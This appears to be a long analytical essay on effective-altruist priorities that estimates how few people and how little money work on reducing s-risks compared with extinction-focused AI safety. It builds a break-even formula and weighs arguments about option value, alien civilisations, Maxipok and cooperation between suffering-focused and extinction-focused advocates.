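Even a problem that people can only guess at may deserve more effort if almost nobody is working on it. Advocates usually quote 80,000 Hours, which estimated in its September 2022 s-risks profile that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. It didn't explain how it reached that number. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, from about the same time, it estimated that around 300 people were working directly on catastrophic risks from AI, at least six times as many.

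The gap has since widened. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000, citing a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. It also says that readers who switched to AI risk would probably be among the first 10,000 people to do so.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says the 2025 count is probably too low, because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AGI. That is still a small number, since the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

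### Who works on s-risks now?

Daniel said in 2017 that the Center on Long-Term Risk, then under a different name, was the only effective altruist organisation he knew of that explicitly focused on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering has since started to focus on them too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the older organisation, began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. Its entry on the British Charity Commission's register, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, shows spending of £1.72 million in 2022, £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. Its income fell over the same period, from £3.38 million to £2.31 million.

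Much of the 2024 spending did not pay for research, so total spending overstates research effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) shows £857,000 for staff and about £1 million for premises, including rent, a provision for repairs and the write-off of improvements to an office the charity was leaving.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts give an average of 17 staff in 2024, up from 13 in 2023. Its *Team* page listed nine in November 2026, six of them researchers, along with four research affiliates and eight summer fellows. The organisation has probably shrunk, though the comparison is rough because the accounts may include people on short contracts whom the page would list separately.

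The Center on Long-Term Risk also changed leaders twice in 2025. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director. Taylor left for Forethought at the end of August, having decided, according to the center, that other longtermist priorities offered more chance to do good. Cook stayed on, and Niels Warncke now leads the experimental research. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives a fundraising target of $400,000 to complete the 2026 budget, pay for new staff and computing, and keep a year's spending in reserve. The target is therefore only part of what the center expected to spend.

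The Center for Reducing Suffering is much smaller. Its annual budget has historically been around $125,000, but after growing from three people to seven, it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). When a reader asked how seven people could live on that, co-founder Tobias Baumann replied that many were part-time, making about five full-time equivalents, and that he didn't need a regular salary. The center's *2024 Financial Report* (2024) shows that it spent about £90,000 between January and October 2024, nearly all on salaries.

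### Who pays for it?

The Center for Reducing Suffering, the smaller organisation, gets all of its money from individual donors, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The Center on Long-Term Risk also has institutional funders, including Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, matters most for judging how neglected the work is. Jonas Vollmer co-founded it and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and its priorities overlap heavily with the s-risk agenda. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare as priorities, and reports about $30 million in grants in 2025. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile, written by the nonprofit, says it deploys up to $100 million a year,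 but that figure includes investments and animal welfare.

The two s-risk organisations together spend a little over $3 million a year, based on their 2024 figures. 80,000 Hours estimates that up to about $1 billion goes to AI alignment and control, some 300 times as much, though it gives this only as an order of magnitude.

The few donors also have close ties to the work. People and organisations connected to the Center on Long-Term Risk gave more than half of its income in 2023 and about a fifth in 2024. The Center could therefore lose funding if one of them loses interest. In 2022 it had a funding shortfall and was seeking at least $750,000.

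### Narrow and broad counts

The two organisations have 16 staff, or 28 people including affiliates and the 2026 summer fellows. Even with independent researchers included, "fewer than 50" still looks right four years later.

However, this count depends on what people say they are working on. Someone who studies how AI agents can avoid destructive conflict may do the same experiments whether or not they have heard of s-risks. Three fields overlap especially closely with the causes of s-risks:

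- **Power concentration.** 80,000 Hours says that only tens of people focus directly on stopping anyone from using AI to concentrate power.
- **AI welfare.** 80,000 Hours says "only a handful" of people work on how to treat digital minds. This seems too low, since 18 digital minds researchers answered Caviola and Saad's survey in early 2025. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* offers fellowships to people who want to move into the field, so the number is probably rising.
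- **Cooperative AI.** This is research on helping AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, which also promised $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invites research on risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, that call alone would pay for about 67 years of one person's work.

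The table gives this as a range, based on reading "tens" as 20 to 90, an assumed 18 to 50 people in AI welfare, and a guess of 50 to 200 in cooperative AI. The upper ends start from 80,000 Hours' limit of 50 instead of 28, to allow for independent researchers.

| Who counts | People | Extra effort from one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the two s-risk organisations | 16 | 6% |
| Also their affiliates and summer fellows | 28 | 4% |
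| Also power concentration and AI welfare | About 65–190 | 0.5–1.5% |
| Also cooperative AI | About 115–390 | 0.3–0.9% |
| Everyone working on the main risks from AGI | 1,100 to a few thousand | Under 0.1% |

The last row is too broad, because much of that work would do little about s-risks. Daniel gave the toy example of making a superintelligent AI shut itself down after 1,000 years. This would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, since the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone, but it would prevent suffering that might otherwise last for millions of years. A researcher thinking only about extinction would have little reason to look for such a measure.

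But the narrowest count is also misleading, partly because s-risk researchers helped build the neighbouring fields. The Center on Long-Term Risk advised Macroscopic Ventures, which then had a different name, while Macroscopic was helping cooperative AI grow. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since helped pay for the Center's experiments on spite.

The right row depends on the risk. Someone who includes permanent AI-backed dictatorships when estimating the scale of s-risks also has to count the people trying to prevent them. The narrow count is fair for a narrower problem, such as getting AI systems to adopt surrogate goals, but then the scale should include only the suffering that surrogate goals could prevent. The field is small by either count. The claim that *nobody else* is working on the causes of s-risks was already false in 2017, as Daniel acknowledged, and is even less accurate now.

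### Cheap progress or a dead end?

A neglected problem may offer easy early progress, or people may have looked into it and found little worth doing. Daniel thought there may be "low-hanging fruits" because existing work on existential risk is not designed to reduce s-risks.

People also have reasons to avoid the subject that are unrelated to tractability. It is unpleasant, it sounds like science fiction, and the potential victims can't vote or donate. AI safety was in a similar position not long ago. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", and the field has since attracted over a thousand researchers and the attention of governments. So a strange-sounding problem can be neglected for bad reasons, but we can't infer from this example how often that happens, because people forget the strange ideas that failed.

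The best evidence for the pessimistic view comes from people who know the work well. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton reported becoming increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risks, meaning that nobody can tell whether they reduce or increase suffering. After directing the research for six months, Taylor expected to do more good elsewhere.

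Both are still involved in the subject. Taylor planned to look for ways to contribute to s-risk reduction, and both now sit on the Center on Long-Term Risk's board. S-risk work could also be useful even though Taylor chose something else, because the alternative may have been better or suited Taylor more.

Macroscopic Ventures' spending is less personal evidence. It cares about the same dangers and could afford to multiply the budgets of both s-risk organisations, yet most of its grants go elsewhere. It may have concluded that explicit s-risk research has few good uses for more money. Or it may think that the best way to reduce s-risks is through larger fields that don't use the term, in which case counting only explicit s-risk work makes the problem look more neglected than it is.

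To illustrate how much the departures should matter, suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that good opportunities exist, and thinks a research leader is twice as likely to leave if there are none. After one departure the chance falls to one in three, and after two independent ones to one in five. Clifton and Taylor were colleagues who knew the same arguments, so their departures count for less than two independent ones. Even the fall to one in five divides the expected value of the work by only 2.5, while the s-risk field is about 39 times smaller than AI alignment and safety (using the counts of 28 and 1,100).

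So the departures alone would not cancel the advantage of working in a neglected field. But that advantage is as large as a factor of 39 only if doubling a field of 28 people achieves as much as doubling a field of 1,100. The first few dozen people would then have to be far more productive than those who come later, and the pessimists doubt that they are.

Clifton's reason also weakens the advocates' case more than a shortage of projects would. If an intervention does more harm than good, an extra person does more harm when the work is neglected, because each newcomer has a larger effect. And if nobody can tell whether the intervention helps or harms, the small number of people working on it is no reason to join or to stay away.

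### How could anyone tell?

Little work has gone into the search so far. If the two organisations and their predecessors averaged 12 people over 12 years, which is probably an overestimate, they have put in about 150 person-years, including time spent on administration and events. The 1,100 people in AI safety do that much work in about seven weeks. Finding little after such a small effort would be weak evidence that there is little to find, though the evidence might be stronger if many capable people had considered the field and decided against working in it.

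A survey of former summer fellows could help to settle that. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 57 from 2020 to 2025, of whom three are now on its staff and two are affiliates. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023), presenting the fellowship as a springboard for junior researchers, noted that others had gone to organisations such as Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. They may have left because there was no job for them, because they couldn't find a useful project or because they cared more about something else. The survey could ask why they left and whether they would come back for the same salary. If most said they would, the field would be short of money and jobs. The pessimists would have a much stronger case if most said they had run out of promising ideas.

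A funder could also test the claim of neglect directly by offering several million dollars for s-risk projects and having reviewers compare the proposals with ordinary AI safety grants. Many strong proposals would suggest that good work had been neglected. The existing evidence is slight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's grant fund made three grants in 2024, totalling about £129,000, and ended the year with almost the same amount unspent. That could mean good applications were scarce, or just that the fund keeps a reserve.

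OpenAI's and Anthropic's interest in the persona experiments suggests that a small team can produce results that larger ones want. This is some evidence that early progress on AI safety takes few resources. For s-risks, progress should also be judged by whether more researchers would resolve the doubts about backfiring or keep finding new ones.

Outsiders can't easily check how neglected the work is, because much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on when interventions are safe remains unpublished. If they find nothing written on a question, they can't tell whether nobody has tried to answer it or several people tried and gave up. A public list of abandoned projects, with the reasons for dropping each one, would help.

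## How does each judgment move effort between suffering and extinction?

Someone who has settled on views about probability, tractability and neglectedness still has to combine them. For a donor with one more dollar to give, what matters is how s-risk work compares with the alternative, which is usually extinction-focused work. The extra dollar does more good against s-risks if

(relative probability) × (relative badness) × (relative reduction per extra dollar) > 1.

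Each term is the figure for s-risks divided by the figure for extinction. The last term compares the *share* of each risk that the dollar removes. Cutting a risk from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of it, and so does cutting one from 0.5% to 0.4%. Anyone who measures reductions in percentage points has already taken probability into account and should leave out the first term. Every term must also use the same definition of an s-risk.

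### Counting neglectedness only once

Neglectedness has no separate term because the third term already includes it. An extra dollar removes a larger share of a risk when few people work on it. The AI safety field is about 39 times as large as the s-risk field. If doubling either field would remove the same share of its risk, and researchers cost the same in both, the third term is 39. A donor who multiplied by 39 again because s-risks are neglected would count the same advantage twice.

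A donor can just as easily leave neglectedness out. "A tenth as tractable" might mean that an extra dollar removes a tenth as large a share of the risk, or that doubling the field does. In the second case, the donor still has to multiply by 39 to account for neglectedness, which turns a tenth into 3.9.

### Three cases

The inputs below are invented. "Tractable" here means the share of the risk that an extra dollar removes.

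| S-risks compared with extinction | Relative probability | Relative reduction per extra dollar | How bad s-risks must be for the dollar to go to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely, half as tractable | 1 | 1/2 | More than 2 times as bad |
| A tenth as likely, a tenth as tractable | 1/10 | 1/10 | More than 100 times as bad |
| A fiftieth as likely, ten times as tractable because so few people work on them | 1/50 | 10 | More than 5 times as bad |

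In the second case, the two factors of one-tenth multiply to one-hundredth, so only an s-risk more than 100 times as bad as extinction would justify spending the dollar on it. If the donor had meant a tenth as tractable per doubling of the field, the threshold would fall to about 2.6 times as bad.

The forum commenter who guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than existential catastrophes also guessed that the available interventions against them are perhaps ten times less effective. On those figures, an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as an existential catastrophe for work on s-risks to take priority. The commenter agreed that anyone who considers an s-risk a million times as bad should mostly worry about s-risks.

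### How ethics sets the badness term

If only the welfare of future beings counts, the harm of extinction equals the value the future would have had. An s-risk that replaces that future loses the same value and adds suffering.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average future in which humanity survives contains 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and that an s-risk would replace it with 100 units of suffering and no happiness. Someone who gives a unit of suffering *k* times the weight of a unit of happiness values the average future at 100 − *k*. Extinction would lose that value, and the s-risk would be worse than extinction by 100*k*.

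| Weight on suffering (*k*) | Loss from extinction | Loss from the s-risk | How many times as bad the s-risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 199 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,090 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,050 | 101 |
| 90 | 10 | 9,010 | 901 |
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | Extinction is no loss |

With equal weights, the s-risk is only about twice as bad as extinction, so a classical utilitarian would prioritize it only if it were fairly likely or fairly easy to prevent. Weighting suffering 50 times as heavily brings the ratio just past the threshold of 100 in the second case above. At higher weights the ratio climbs steeply, mainly because extinction looks less and less bad.

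Expectations about ordinary futures matter as well. If the average future held only 10 units of happiness, even someone with equal weights would consider the same s-risk 12 times as bad as extinction. Another forum commenter put this as a simple rule: preventing extinction is worthwhile as long as a person's weight on suffering is lower than the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future. (The table leaves out the deaths of everyone now alive, which is most people's main reason for opposing extinction.)

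When people are unsure about the badness term, its average depends on which outcome they are unsure about. Someone might think an s-risk is equally likely to be 1,000 times as bad as extinction or exactly as bad. If their doubt is about the s-risk, it is about 500 times as bad on average. But if they are sure the s-risk is 1,000 units bad and think extinction is equally likely to be 1 unit bad or 1,000, extinction averages about 500 units, so the s-risk is only about twice as bad. At a threshold of 100, the dollar would go to s-risks in the first case and to extinction in the second.

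### Downside-focused and upside-focused priorities

Lukas Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends securing very good ones. Classical utilitarianism gives equal weight to happiness and suffering, but Gloor counts it as upside-focused because there seems to be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If the future looked terrible and nobody could do much to bring about a good one, the same theory would be downside-focused. Gloor estimates very roughly that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

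In one of Gloor's examples, the world stays as it is today indefinitely in a tenth of possible futures, with all suffering confined to Earth. Another tenth contain astronomical suffering and almost no happiness. If the suffering in the second group is a million times Earth's, turning every future in the first group into a paradise would prevent 0.1 Earths' worth of suffering on average, while lowering the chance of the second group by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 Earths' worth. This is why Gloor thinks people with downside-focused values should leave the pursuit of utopia to others and concentrate on the worst futures.

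Someone with upside-focused values thinks the largest difference in value is between a small paradise on Earth and one spread across many galaxies. They would rate a galaxy where 99% of beings flourish and 1% live in misery as close to the best outcome, while someone with strongly downside-focused values would count it as a bad outcome. Both would welcome a remedy aimed at the cause of the misery. Only people with the strictest downside-focused views would favour a remedy that also got rid of the happy lives.

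One reader objected that the downside-focused group lumps together people who disagree about almost everything. Someone who counts only suffering might prefer an empty universe, while someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness would nearly always side with a classical utilitarian. Gloor replied that the labels are about which projects people should support, and that views about the long-term future tend to fall into two clusters on that question. This justifies using the labels to choose projects, but the reader was right that they are a poor guide to whether a person wants humanity to survive. Gloor agrees that a view can be downside-focused about future beings and still give high priority to preventing extinction for the sake of people alive now.

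### Does preventing extinction lower or raise suffering?

Preventing extinction could also increase or reduce suffering, because humanity, if it survives, may spread suffering through space or relieve it. The comparison so far leaves out such effects of one kind of work on the other's risk. The Sentience Institute points out that giving priority to preventing extinction assumes that survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value.

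Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend that assumption for most views that judge acts by their effects on welfare. Several of their arguments are meant for people who are pessimistic about humanity's future. If humans die out, somebody else may settle the same region of space and behave worse. The universe may already contain suffering that humanity's descendants could relieve. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes, after which survivors might rebuild with crueller values or rush into an AI arms race. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes has half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction itself. They also describe the most sceptical person they can construct, who is strongly focused on suffering, unlikely to change their mind and at odds with most people's values. They think even this person would probably find targeted work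 against extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral", with high uncertainty.

Part of DiGiovanni's long critique of this case is about ethics. On symmetric views, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. This implies that a world with billions of people in constant agony can be better than one where everybody is blissful, if the first world also has a vast enough population whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni takes it as a reason to give more credence to views on which nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. On those views, a mostly happy future could still be worse than nothing. But they also have implausible implications, and DiGiovanni argues only that we should be seriously uncertain between them and symmetric views.

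The rest of the critique is about what humanity would do. DiGiovanni considers wild animals one of the best suffering-focused reasons to want humans to survive, because people might one day help animals that would otherwise keep starving and being eaten. However, even a one-in-a-million chance that people spread wildlife, or simulations of it, across the equivalent of a million Earths would add as much expected suffering as all the wildlife on this one. The same arithmetic applies to a one-in-a-million chance of rescuing animals on a million other planets, so the argument depends on whether people are more likely to spread wildlife or rescue it. DiGiovanni expects spreading to be more likely, since environmentalists already resist interfering with nature and the agents that fill space will probably be inclined to create more life.

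DiGiovanni accepts that efforts against extinction often promote international cooperation, but replies that anyone who wants more cooperation could work on it directly. DiGiovanni adds that even if preventing extinction does more good than harm, other work might do more good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave open how much each kind of project deserves, so these points don't refute their conclusion, but they do limit its use in deciding where the next dollar should go.

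Brauner and Grosse-Holz have the better case for someone with roughly symmetric values, but the effect could go in either direction for someone with strongly suffering-focused values.

### It depends on the cause of extinction

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would probably leave survivors. Gloor guesses that a large catastrophe of this kind has an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement, and infers that preventing all of them would make settlement 10–20% more likely. That seems too high unless one of these catastrophes is otherwise certain to happen. If the chance of one is 10%, preventing it raises the chance of settlement by no more than about 2 percentage points. Gloor also thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse than the present one, which favours preventing these catastrophes. Gloor tentatively concludes that preventing them is slightly bad for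 downside-focused values, but the two effects are close enough that new evidence could reverse this conclusion.

Extinction caused by AI is different because the AI might settle space itself. 80,000 Hours notes that technological progress could continue after an AI has wiped out humanity, and that animals or digital minds might still suffer. Someone who hopes extinction would end suffering therefore has little reason to expect that from an AI takeover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a future shaped by human values would be better on nearly every moral view than one shaped by an AI with arbitrary goals. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that the AI would cause slightly less suffering.

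Gloor expects ordinary work on AI alignment to be only neutral or slightly good for downside-focused values, mainly because of the danger of near misses, but very good if researchers take care to avoid the worst failures. Much of the work on preventing extinction is now about AI, so this overlap with reducing suffering probably matters more in practice than the dispute over pandemics and nuclear war.

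### Can people leave the decision to their descendants?

Some effective altruists think humanity should survive first and decide about space later. Future people will know more, and if they conclude that settling space would cause too much suffering, they can stay on Earth. Extinction would take that choice away. Philosophers and economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Gloor reports that some people consider this argument strong enough to make preventing extinction the top priority even for someone who gives upside-focused views a credence of only 1–20%.

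To use the option well, future people would need good values and a sound understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on their conclusion despite strong economic pressure, and stop every group that wanted to leave anyway. But a civilisation that could do all this would probably avoid causing much suffering if it did settle space. Most of the danger comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not use the option.

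If 95% of expected future suffering comes from futures run by people or AIs who don't care about it, careful descendants could prevent at most the other 5%. In a rough model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and option value was only 0.07. A section of a philosophy thesis, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, reaches a similar conclusion, but it isn't independent support because its author credits the arguments to earlier writers.

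Tomasik adds that more knowledge often brings more power, and that if computing power suddenly became abundant, people would probably use it to create many more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

Gloor thinks the option value argument still deserves some weight. Even thoughtful descendants would have some remaining risks to reduce, and they might discover a moral or scientific consideration that changes the overall assessment. Option value is therefore a modest reason to prevent extinction, and a stronger one for people who are less sure of their values.

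### Would someone else settle space?

A suffering-focused person who hopes humanity stays on Earth has to consider whether aliens would settle space instead. In Tomasik's model, human settlement causes less expected suffering than leaving space to aliens only if the chance that they arrive is above 75%. This threshold assumes that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, and that a human-descended civilisation would cause 0.5 units if human values guide it and 1 unit if they lose control, with a 50% chance of each.

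More generally, if *q* is the chance that human values lose control and *h* is the suffering caused when they keep it, then the threshold for *P* is

*q* + *h* × (1 − *q*).

Lowering *q* to 20% reduces the threshold to 60%, as does lowering *h* to 0.2 while keeping *q* at 50%. If people are no kinder than aliens, *h* is 1 and the threshold is 100%, so human settlement can never be better.

Tomasik also varies the amount of suffering a rogue AI causes, *r*, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold becomes (*r* + 0.5) ÷ (*r* + 1). It is 50% if a rogue AI causes no suffering, 75% if it causes 1 unit and 95% if it causes 9. When rogue AI accounts for most of the danger, humans' greater kindness hardly matters, because it has no effect once humans or aliens have lost control.

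Tomasik doubts that *P* is above 75%. But *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* estimates that other civilisations would eventually take 84% of what humanity could have claimed. If suffering is proportional to resources, this is equivalent to a *P* of 84%, just over the threshold. Settling space from Earth would then cause about 11% less suffering than leaving it to others. However, the same series also considers the hypothesis that civilisations produce similar value, which would raise *h* towards 1. If *h* were 1, staying at home would cause 16% less suffering than settling.

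DiGiovanni points out that a new intelligent species on Earth would need millions of years to evolve, and aliens might need billions. By then, either could reach less of the universe than humanity could now, so they would cause less suffering.

An introduction to the same series, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, suggests that if both hypotheses hold, effort should move from ensuring humanity's survival to improving what humanity creates if it survives. This also applies on symmetric values. If others would replace 84% of the good that humanity could do, extinction would lose only 16% of that good, and a given s-risk would become about six times as bad relative to extinction.

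### Is existential risk all that matters?

Many longtermists have followed Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, making the future 5% less valuable.

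They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

- **Existential impact:** the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by how good the future would have been.
- **Trajectory impact:** the new probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in how good the future is.

If the original future is worth 100, the world government has an existential impact of 1% × 100 = 1 and a trajectory impact of 100% × −5 = −5. The total is −4, but following Maxipok would still mean forming the government.

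Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because small changes in quality would then be rare. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to expect such a split. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is right and do it. They answer that a permanent dictator could learn what is right and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Another is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any other, which would make all other uses nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about that, but point out that different groups might each control part of space and only some might use it well. The future's value could then fall anywhere between the two extremes.

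The reason most relevant to s-risks is that value may have a ceiling. Many people feel that a happy, free civilisation of a hundred billion people is about as good as things need to get. MacAskill and Assadi reply that suffering has no matching floor, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst possible future would then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Human survival would have a negative expected value if the chance of that future were slightly above 1 in 10^22. They present this as a problem for defenders of Maxipok. It also gives someone who thinks a modest utopia is good enough an unusually strong reason to worry about s-risks, although relying on a probability that small raises the difficulties of fanaticism.

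MacAskill and Assadi dispute another defence of Maxipok, that the effects of anything short of a catastrophe fade over time. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking that its goals haven't changed. Groups that claim distant star systems early might be able to defend them forever. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as what rights digital minds have and who controls resources in space.

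Their argument moves effort away from preventing extinction, but not necessarily towards reducing s-risks. They count making a good future 5% better just as much as making a terrible one less likely. In their two-part division, they also give every existential catastrophe the same value, so turning a galaxy of torture into a painless extinction would change neither part. To cover s-risks, the division would need a third part for changes in how bad the catastrophes are.

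A commenter on the paper's summary, *Against Maxipok*, objected that Maxipok may be a useful rule of thumb even if it is false as a strict principle. In a forum debate on the same choice, *Discussion Thread* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubted that the two sides are as distinct as people think, because much of the risk of global catastrophe doesn't involve literal extinction.

### Why advocates recommend cooperation

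Some people who care most about suffering conclude that humanity's survival would do more harm than good. The main writers who take that possibility seriously still advise against opposing efforts to prevent extinction, and strongly advise against trying to make extinction more likely.

Tomasik argues that somebody will develop the technology for settling space anyway, and that those who do will hold most of the power. Suffering reducers have a very small chance of stopping them and a much better chance of bargaining with them, accepting expansion in return for safeguards. To use invented numbers, a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering is worth less than a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. The bargain also helps if settlement turns out to reduce suffering, which Tomasik considers about 30% likely.

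Opposing groups can also waste money by cancelling out each other's work. Tomasik suggests that they agree to drop campaigns against each other and fund something both want. Because the groups will face this choice many times, Tomasik compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The strategies that did best in a series of computer tournaments never betrayed the other player first, though they did retaliate. By analogy, suffering reducers should start by cooperating, and could withdraw some of their help if the other side gave nothing in return.

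Another reason is reputation. Most people already want to prevent suffering, but Tomasik fears that hostility or violence by a few activists could turn them against the whole cause, much as the Unabomber's attacks have tainted critics of technology. DiGiovanni agrees and adds that an attempt to cause extinction could easily produce a lesser catastrophe instead, which might make the survivors' future worse. Both might also be wrong about ethics, which is a strong reason not to do something irreversible that most other moral views condemn.

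Gloor imagines two altruists with identical values but different forecasts. Both give happiness a tenth of the weight they give suffering, but one has become pessimistic about the future after reading new arguments. It would be absurd for the pessimist to sabotage the optimist's work, and Gloor thinks sabotage is no more justified when people disagree about values.

The obligations are mutual. Gloor suggests that people who work to prevent extinction should offset any harm to downside-focused values by supporting some work on s-risks. The forum commenter with the threshold of 1,000 proposed a similar compromise, in which everyone spends a little time looking for easy ways to reduce s-risks and suffering-focused people avoid work that tends to make extinction more likely. The terms are sensible, but nobody enforces them, and a field of a few dozen people has little to bargain with. The arguments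 from reputation and moral uncertainty are stronger because they hold even if the other side offers nothing.

### Can alignment researchers serve both aims?

Gloor thinks people who already work on AI alignment will have many of the best opportunities to reduce s-risks. Those who first took up s-risks did so because of their values, not because they had the right technical skills. Most promising interventions require a detailed understanding of how advanced AI systems reason and how developers train them, which alignment researchers are more likely to have.

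This also partly answers the worry that the far future is unpredictable. An AI with stable goals will keep pursuing them in circumstances nobody foresaw, so researchers who shape those goals don't have to predict the circumstances. They could try to keep spite out of AI systems, for example, or improve the chances that rival systems coordinate. Much of this work would be useful even if alignment failed, because some misaligned AIs would cause far more suffering than others.

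Gloor thinks alignment work makes some s-risks less likely and others more likely. Because these effects partly offset each other, Gloor expects alignment work to change s-risks less on net than work aimed directly at them. Gloor also thinks AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruists stopped helping. A community could therefore fund both kinds of work and lower both extinction risk and s-risks overall. That is plausible as long as the targeted work doesn't backfire, which is the assumption critics doubt most.

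Gloor asks alignment researchers who enjoy thinking about the big picture to watch for ways to reduce s-risks, and those who already have ideas to pursue them. An hour spent this way takes little away from preventing extinction, so it can be worthwhile even for someone who would never switch fields. In the break-even comparison, the reduction in s-risk per extra dollar may be high here even if s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

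### Which judgments shift effort which way

| Judgment | Towards suffering-focused work | Towards extinction-focused work |
|---|---|---|
| Relative probability | S-risks are about as likely as extinction | S-risks are many times less likely |
| Weight on suffering | Extreme suffering matters far more than great happiness | The two matter about equally |
| Quality of the average future | Mediocre or bad, so extinction loses less | Very good, so extinction loses a great deal |
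| Reduction per extra dollar | Few people work on s-risks and easy progress remains | Nobody knows what to do, or efforts may backfire |
| Option value | Those who cause most suffering would never use the option to stop | Wise descendants will probably be in charge |
| Other civilisations, if suffering matters most | Nobody else would come, or they would be no worse than humans | Others would probably come and cause more suffering |
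| Other civilisations, if values are symmetric | They would replace most of the good that humanity could do | Without humanity, space would stay empty or go to worse hands |
| Lock-in | Values and institutions may soon become permanent, so their quality matters (this also favours improving good futures) | Only extinction has lasting effects |
| Extinction caused by AI | Alignment work risks terrible near misses | An AI that replaced humanity would cause more suffering than people would |
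| Duties to people alive now | Given little weight beside the far future | Given great weight, whatever the far future holds |
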